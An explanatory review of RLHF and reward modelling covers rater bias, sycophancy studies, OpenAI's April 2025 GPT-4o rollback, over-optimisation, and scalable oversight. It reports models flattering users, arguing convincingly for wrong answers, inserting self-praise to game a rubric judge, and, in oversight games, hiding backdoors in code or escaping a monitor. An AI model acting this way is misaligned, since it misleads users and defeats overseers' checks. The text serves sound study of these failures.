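*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists common ways of checking raters: slipping in items with known answers, having experts or AI systems monitor the work, measuring agreement, and writing pay contracts that compare raters with one another. Measuring agreement or comparing raters can't reveal an error they all share. Items with known answers can, but only if they are designed to trigger that error. To detect a preference for confidence, the owners could plant 100 pairs in which the confident answer is wrong. If raters picked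 the wrong answer in 60 of them, that would be about two standard errors above the 50 expected from guessing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a preference for long answers as another bias, and recommends periodic audits because raters' standards can drift.

Inconsistent raters can be systematically more lenient. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. The new verdicts weren't necessarily better, because a rater who gives nearly every request 100 will look very consistent, so the filter may partly select for severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a model trained on the ratings.

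### When raters prefer agreement

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. Human ratings are part of the cause. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

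A small preference can have a large effect once a system selects for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a procedure that draws several candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that 10% of a model's candidates flatter the user and flattering answers always get the highest reward. The user then gets flattery 10% of the time with one candidate and 65% of the time with ten.

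The best recent evidence on how people rate flattery comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared how eleven language models and people answered the same kinds of requests for advice, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

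Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that researchers had set to be either sycophantic or not.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. They also became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live conversations, belief in being right rose by about 25% and willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10%. In one of the other experiments, telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of it but did not significantly change its effect on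 their judgement.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference in ratings may come from disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. A policy that learned from the ratings would move in the same direction either way. All the participants lived in the United States, and some of the eleven models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, so their results show that the incentive exists but not how strongly a given company's training responds to it.

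### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues trained models and then compared what raters believed with what was true, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the second, it wrote a program. The researchers trained two models for reading and one for programming, each with a different reward that imitated human judgement. For each task, people judged the answers that models gave to 250 sampled questions before and after training. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, and could run them on tests they wrote themselves.

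For reading, the reward came from a model trained either on human verdicts about this task or on Chatbot Arena comparisons. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest official tests, which stood in for the simple tests that raters tend to write.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
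|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. It fell by 1.8 points in the Chatbot Arena case, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

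The trained reading models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. These programs were hard to read, so raters relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed them all. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the errors. When Wen and colleagues instead trained on true correctness, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

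*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since seriously criticized the reading results. They examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage. The policy saw only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. In those cases, the policy could only guess and argue for its guess, and the reward model could reward only how well it argued. When they reran the original setup, the policy gave the same option, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers.

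Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer model, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only this version and did not repeat the part with human raters. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

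Wen and colleagues' reply appears in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates real raters, who have no time to check a long article. The second argument is partly reasonable, because people do approve work they haven't checked. But the policy couldn't see the evidence either, so it had no way to earn approval by being right. The experiment still shows that persuasive wrong answers fool reasonably skilled people under time pressure, but it's much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading.

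Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that the incentive to mislead exists. They distinguish paid raters from users, and accept that training on user feedback has already caused trouble in real products. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain that users are a special case because some of them are vulnerable to manipulation, and training for their approval rewards a model for manipulating them.

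### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

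OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the user ratings.

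Before release, the update generally did well on offline tests, which score a model on prepared sets of questions. The small share of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable test results and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

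The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both depended on whether users liked the answers. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to reward flattery, the reward signal and the trial share that bias, so agreement between them adds little evidence that the answers are good. The expert testers instead checked whether the model behaved as OpenAI had said it should.

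After the rollback, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a release even when the A/B results were good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an optional early trial where users could give direct feedback, and promised to announce even small updates.

### Where ratings help, and how to get better ones

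Human ratings can make a model better by a standard that the raters don't control. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected run, the reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena comparisons, and the policy's score rose from 49% to 72% when measured against known answers. That was one run on one task, and some of the gain may have been easy to get because the policy started at the level of guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings are probably sound when one answer is clearly better than the other, which they think is true of many comparisons. OpenAI notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, so it is a good reason to look at an answer, even though it has faults as a score to maximise.

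Using expert raters is the most obvious improvement, because they can catch fluent mistakes that other people miss. But expertise without time may not be enough. Wen and colleagues' raters were experienced and earned more for being right, and they still made mistakes. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, which few developers could afford for every rating. It is cheaper to have ordinary raters do most of the work and experts recheck a random sample. This won't remove a shared bias, but developers can use the sample to estimate its size and direction.

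Another option is to delay the rating until the outcome is known. The coding agent's owners could ask an engineer to rate a bug fix a month later, when it's clear whether the bug came back and a confident explanation has less influence on the rating. But the loop then has to wait a month for each score, and other changes to the software may have affected the result. After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is a similar but less demanding test, because a satisfied user may never have found out that the advice was bad. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic model, so a company that counted returning users as a long-term success could again reward flattery.

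Raters can also compare an answer with a reference, such as a known solution or the passage it is supposed to summarise. The difference between full and shortened passages in Chandna and colleagues' runs suggests how much access to the evidence can matter, although in those runs a reward model did the judging and the policy also gained access to the full passages. References need some care, because a rater may mark down a correct answer that takes a different route. They also exist only where somebody has already done the work, so the owners can compare the agent's answer with an engineer's fix for last year's bugs, but not for a bug that no engineer has managed to fix.

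## Training a reward model and deciding how hard to optimise against it

Suppose the coding agent's owners want clearer explanations of its bug fixes. Raters compare 10,000 pairs of explanations, and the owners train a reward model on the raters' choices. The owners must then decide how far to train the agent towards high predicted scores without over-optimising.

### From choices to scores

A typical reward model is a language model that outputs a single number for each answer instead of text. The usual link between the raters' choices and these numbers is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

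$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With rewards of 1.8 and 0.6, the difference is 1.2, and A wins with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1.2})$, or about 77%. The probability depends only on the difference, so rewards of 101.8 and 100.6 would give the same result, and a single reward can't be interpreted without another to compare it with.

Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard quantity to minimise, which for each pair is

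$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

In the example, this comes to 0.26 if the rater chose A and 1.46 if the rater chose B. The unexpected choice, B, also produces a gradient on the two scores that is more than three times as large. Any errors in the raters' choices carry over to the scores.

### The penalty for moving away from the start

When developers train the policy against the reward model, they usually subtract a penalty from the model's score that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the scores are less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of answers.

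The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose the agent starts out equally likely to give either of two explanations. If training shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or 0.37 nats. If the policy doesn't change, the divergence is zero.

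Training then tries to maximise the average reward minus the penalty:

$$E\left[r(x, y)\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The best policy by this formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to another's by about 7 when $\lambda = 0.5$, and by nearly 500 million when $\lambda = 0.05$. A small penalty therefore permits enormous changes, and it is largely the length of training that limits how far the policy moves. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with a small language model that the policy's behaviour levelled off at about half the shift that the formula implies.

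### How the true score rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and having humans judge them all would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of the pairs, optimised policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

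They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* leaves the policy as it is, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

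The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation then lowers the score. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which takes about 147 candidate answers.

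| Candidates, $n$ | KL divergence in nats | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The proxy score of the chosen answer never falls as $n$ grows, because adding candidates can't lower the maximum, so someone who saw only that score would keep adding them. But 16 candidates give 90% of the best possible gain, so an owner who doesn't know where the peak is loses little by stopping early.

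The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, since reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence for the same gain.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

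Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. Suppose each proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true scores and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Selecting for high proxy scores then also selects for noise that happens to raise the score, so the true score rises by only half a point, on average, for each additional proxy point, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must behave differently or that something else is going wrong. For example, the proxy may overrate a kind of answer that the starting policy rarely gave, such as a very long one.

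Another model assigns the "true" score in this experiment. The curves therefore show what happens when a proxy imperfectly copies its labeller. They leave out the labeller's own mistakes, such as human raters' preference for flattery.

### What more comparisons buy

More data should help the reward model, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than guessing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

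$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, the policy hasn't used everything the data can teach it. If $K$ is larger, further optimisation gains nothing and risks doing harm. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with $\log M$, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, that means about ten times as many candidates. The formula doesn't settle where to start, because the constants depend on how well comparisons on one request carry over to others.

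Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their formula fitted far better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but was harder to distinguish from plain $\log M$, which fitted the smallest proxy about equally well. Under both formulas, returns diminish quickly. The experiments used no human raters and only approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting answers from a fixed policy, so the advice on how far to train a real policy is still largely theoretical.

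### What reward-model benchmarks measure

A developer can test a reward model with little compute by checking how often it gives the highest score to an answer known to be better. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a widely used test that does this. Each case has a request, a good answer and a worse one, such as a correct program and one with a bug, so random guessing would score 50%. Many models now score close to the maximum, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists a best average of 93.6%. Overlap between the benchmark and training data may have helped some models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of the Skywork reward model removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the benchmark's prompts. As that paper's title indicates, a better score doesn't always mean less bias.

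RewardBench 2 is harder. It has 1,865 requests, most of them from real users and previously unpublished. The reward model usually has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The test covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". It also includes questions with several equally good answers, where a reward model shouldn't strongly prefer one of them. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, the best model averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions.

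An earlier Skywork model scored 93.1% on the first benchmark and 73.1% on the second. The new format accounts for part of the drop. A model that beats one wrong answer 93.1% of the time would beat three about 81% of the time if its errors were independent. The questions are probably harder too, which would account for the remaining 8 points.

Later benchmarks cover other uses. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on answers that mix text and images, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether they can follow individual preferences.

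How well these scores predict a trained policy's quality depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% could produce similarly good policies. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from different kinds of requests. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model.

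Other work has also found that reward model benchmarks predict policy quality poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. For *Personalized RewardBench*, the rank correlation between benchmark scores and results after reinforcement learning was 0.37, which is weak but higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 of the two alternatives compared.

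### Why accuracy is not enough

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them, because it strengthens an answer according to how far its reward exceeds what the policy usually receives. Suppose one reward model scores three explanations 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both rank the explanations correctly, but the policy would learn almost nothing from the first model's scores because they are so close together.

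Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how training time depends on the *reward variance*, the spread of rewards across the answers that a policy is likely to give. They prove that the minimum training time for a given gain grows at least as fast as the variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the guaranteed minimum is ten times longer. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for training one policy can work poorly for another.

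They also ran an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a stronger reward model as the source of truth. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a published dataset. For comparison, they squeezed the true rewards closer together without changing their order. All the models' rewards were on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
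|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were squeezed close together improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models. After one pass through the training requests, the gain in true reward correlated positively with reward variance (0.83) and weakly negatively with accuracy on the policy's answers (−0.28). These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them deliberately extreme, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because a policy that learns from an inaccurate reward model stops improving sooner and may get worse.

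A reward model's accuracy can be a misleading guide to how well it will train a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models as judges to compare pairs of stories in a creative writing task. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while "answer-only" judges gave just the verdict. The thinking judges agreed more often with a larger gold judge on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the gold judge gave higher ratings to stories from policies trained with the answer-only judges.

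This doesn't mean that reasoning makes a judge worse for training policies, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge was itself an answer-only model, so it may have favoured policies trained with judges like itself. A limited check with another judge was inconclusive.

It may help to check a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of judges' verdicts on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained using those judges. A score that also counted whether their reasoning was sound correlated at 0.95. But the verdict accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and differences that small would predict little in any case.

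### Ensembles and edits to the reward model

An *ensemble* combines several reward models, for example by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but averaging does not remove an error they all share, just as adding human raters does not remove an error all the raters share. Earlier research found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but, in the words of the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, "do not eliminate reward hacking", the usual term for earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated.

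*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison in which an ensemble of reward models from different families and a penalty for long answers each led to lower judged quality than using no remedy. Its explanation is that general fixes don't address what a particular reward model scores too highly. Policies learned to invent specific details under one reward model and to deflect questions under another. A length penalty wouldn't stop a policy from inventing details, since it can invent them in a short answer.

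Developers can estimate the effect of an edit before training on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues collect answers from the current policy and score them with both the old and the new reward model. They then check whether some feature of the answers, such as length, goes together with the change in score:

$$\text{change in the feature} \approx \kappa \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(\text{feature},\ \text{new reward} - \text{old reward})$$

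The constant $\kappa$ is estimated from training runs. The covariance is positive when the feature and the change in reward rise together. For example, if the new reward model adds 0.1 to the score of a 200-word explanation and 0.3 to that of a 400-word one, the agent will probably start writing longer explanations.

Across the tests, this method predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast, and it explained 82% of the change after 200 training steps. It also ranked artificial edits by how much they would widen the gap between proxy and gold scores, but this ranking was good only for the first 30 steps. By step 200 it had reversed, although the ranking of real upgrades held. The analysis also left out two edits that raised the reward for closing summaries and lowered it for headings, because the policy's answers had grown uncontrollably long. With one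 edit, 48% of the answers hit the length limit.

### Fresh labels as the policy changes

To keep the reward model accurate as the agent changes, the owners could save part of their rating budget and collect new comparisons on its latest explanations. The table from Razin and colleagues suggests this can help. Training on the policy's own answers raised accuracy on those answers from 58.7% to 66.0%, but accuracy on the dataset's answers fell from 76.2% to 63.0%. Training on an equal mix of the two kept most of the accuracy on both. The labels were for answers from the starting policy, so the experiment doesn't show how often a developer should collect new ones during training.

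A cheaper option is to have a stronger judge recheck a random sample of answers during training and deduct reward for the bad ones. The designer can check often with small deductions or rarely with large ones. For example, a bad answer loses 0.2 points on average whether it has a 20% chance of a 1-point deduction or a 2% chance of a 10-point deduction. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found that, at the same average deduction, frequent mild checks raised judged quality, while rare severe ones barely changed it. It may therefore be better to spend a fixed budget for expert checks on many light checks throughout training than on a few severe ones.

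### Rubrics, rules and a policy that praised itself

A *rubric* breaks a judgement into written criteria. The owners could ask a judge model whether an explanation names the cause of the bug, describes the fix correctly and mentions any side effects, instead of asking which explanation is better. This makes the verdicts easier to inspect, but a poor rubric can cause errors of its own. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) sorts the mistakes of rubric-based judges on RewardBench 2 by the fault in the rubric, with a separate category for mistakes the rubric didn't cause.

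A policy can also learn to manipulate a judge that uses a rubric. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model to predict how a computer will respond to an agent's action, such as the text a terminal will show after a command. A judge model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency. The predicting model learned to insert self-praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both tricks raised the score without making the predictions more accurate.

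In response, the team added rule-based checks, in which a program tests whether part of a prediction is correct, and combined the judge's scores with these checks in a ratio of 9 to 1. They also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the computer's response was fully predictable, so that praise earned no reward in those cases. Finally, they removed the policy's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction.

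The rule-based checks may not be enough on their own. Both scores go up to 25, so if the ratio is a weighting of the two scores for the same answer, passing a check is worth 2.5 points. Self-praise that raised the judge's score by 3 points would add 2.7, more than the answer would lose by failing the check. Requiring exact matches and hiding the reasoning remove some opportunities for self-praise. The coding agent's owners could similarly run its tests to check any claim that a bug is fixed, and use the judge model only for matters such as clarity.

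Simpler rewards didn't solve the problem. The team tried asking the judge which was closer to the real response, the new prediction or one from the starting policy, but training was slow and the verdicts were unstable when both predictions were plausible. They also tried asking whether a prediction could have come from a real computer, but this hardly worked because the judge rejected too many good predictions, including some nearly identical to the real response.

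### When to stop

Stopping early is the simplest remedy, and it works even when nobody knows what the reward model gets wrong. In Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiment, one policy trained by a thinking judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy trained by an untuned and much less accurate judge was ahead, at 542. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses, and on the usual scale the first policy's best version would beat its final one in about 85% of comparisons. Keeping the best version would have avoided the decline.

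The KL penalty isn't clearly better than stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, a stronger one made the policy settle sooner, much as ending training earlier would, but it didn't change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The owners need evidence from outside the reward model to decide when to stop training. They could save a copy of the agent every 50 training steps and have experts compare 200 of each copy's explanations with the starting version's. The estimated rate at which experts prefer each copy would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a small dip could easily be chance. Picking the best of ten saved copies also favours those that scored well by chance, so the owners should test the chosen copy again on new requests before accepting it.

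## Supervising work that people cannot check unaided

The owners can use expert comparisons to decide when to stop training only while the experts can see which version is better. Suppose the coding agent rewrites a payment system of 200,000 lines, and the owners want to know whether the result is secure. Their tests cover the faults somebody thought of, and no engineer can read that much code closely enough to find the rest. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) call this the problem of *scalable oversight*, or supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs.

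The owners could use another AI system to help check the work. But then someone has to supervise the helper's training, and if the helper is good enough to be useful, its work may be hard to check too.

### The argument by induction

Two proposals from 2018 start from work that people can judge and build upwards. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed *iterated amplification*, which works like this:

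1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives these to copies of the current model.
2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the hard question.
3. Training teaches the next model to give that combined answer directly.
4. The person repeats the process with the next model and harder questions.

To check whether a payment system is secure, an engineer might ask whether a customer can change the amount after approval, then keep splitting that question until each part is about one short function.

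In recursive reward modelling, from Jan Leike and colleagues, people first train an agent on work they can judge. That agent helps them judge the next agent's work, and their assisted judgements train the next reward model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the result as a series of increasingly capable reward models that help to train increasingly powerful systems.

Both proposals rest on the argument that supervision can reach any level if people can supervise the first helper, and if people with a trustworthy helper can always supervise a slightly stronger one. This requires people to judge the starting tasks well, but unaided raters share biases even on fairly simple work. People must also judge harder work better with a helper than alone. Bowman and colleagues found some early evidence that they can. People who chatted with an unreliable language model did substantially better on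 the test tasks than either the model or unaided people.

Iterated amplification also requires that hard questions can be split into easier ones whose answers together answer the hard question. Questions about single functions, for example, may not reveal a security fault that arises only when five harmless-looking functions interact. The trained model must also be as reliable as the team it learned from, including on questions the team never answered.

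### How small errors add up

Suppose a helper's reliability is the share of its verdicts that are right, and each round keeps 95% of the previous round's reliability. Starting from perfect reliability, the share after $n$ rounds is

$$R_n = 0.95^n$$

After ten rounds this is about 60%. The table shows what could slow or stop the decline.

| What happens in each round | Reliability after 10 rounds | Reliability after 30 rounds |
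|---|---|---|
| The helper keeps 95% | 60% | 21% |
| The helper keeps 99% | 90% | 74% |
| Three helpers that each keep 95% make independent errors and vote | 93% | 80% |
| The helper keeps 95%, and an outside check then repairs a fifth of all errors | 84% | 83% |

Better helpers and voting slow the decline but don't stop it. The outside check stops it because it repairs more errors when there are more of them. This works only if the check still finds a fifth of the errors in round 30, when the work is hardest, and doesn't make the same mistakes as the helper.

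The 95% is an assumption. A helper might lose much more in one round, or might learn to do better than its supervisor. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of two error rates for each round: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Anyone applying these guarantees has to supply the rates for their own case.

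### When the supervised system outgrows its supervisor

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often oversight succeeds. They treated it as a game between a "Guard", which tries to prevent bad behaviour, and a usually stronger "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. Language models played four such games, and the researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. With ratings $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

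$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

They measured each model's general skill by its Chatbot Arena rating. They then modelled its rating in each game as flat below some level of general skill, rising in a straight line above it, and flat again once more skill no longer helps. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed when the final system's general skill is rated 400 points higher than the first overseer's.

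| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Secretly eliminates the other players | Finds the culprit through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer | Judges which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Inspects the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company | Plays the company's monitor | 9.4% |

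These rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate's rate of 51.7% is the highest, but it is hardly better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

The estimates already allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of success and choose the number of steps that gives the best result. Whether extra steps help depends on whether the overseer or the model being overseen has the easier role. Suppose the total gap is 400 points and ratings in the game rise point for point with general skill.

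| Number of steps | Success if the two roles are equally easy | Success if the Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard, but they also give oversight more chances to fail. A long chain therefore makes sense only where Guards gain more from general skill than Houdinis do. This was true in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, so the best number of steps grew with the skill gap. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more, and two steps were best only over a limited range. Stronger Houdinis there were more likely to produce a fault that worked at all, but they were no better at hiding it.

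Engels and colleagues told the models to cheat, and they calculated the chains from separate single-step games, assuming the steps were independent. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a real laboratory would fail. The method is still useful for calculating the consequences of a known failure rate. If each yearly handover had a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control would halve about every 6.6 years.

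### Showing the judge a critique

A model can help a rater by listing an answer's faults. For the payment system, it might name a function and give an input that makes the function charge the wrong amount. An engineer could take days to find that input but can test it in a minute.

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) wrote critiques of code for human reviewers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that such critiques have helped people find flaws in code and summaries, although the critics sometimes described problems that didn't exist. It also cites earlier work in which larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

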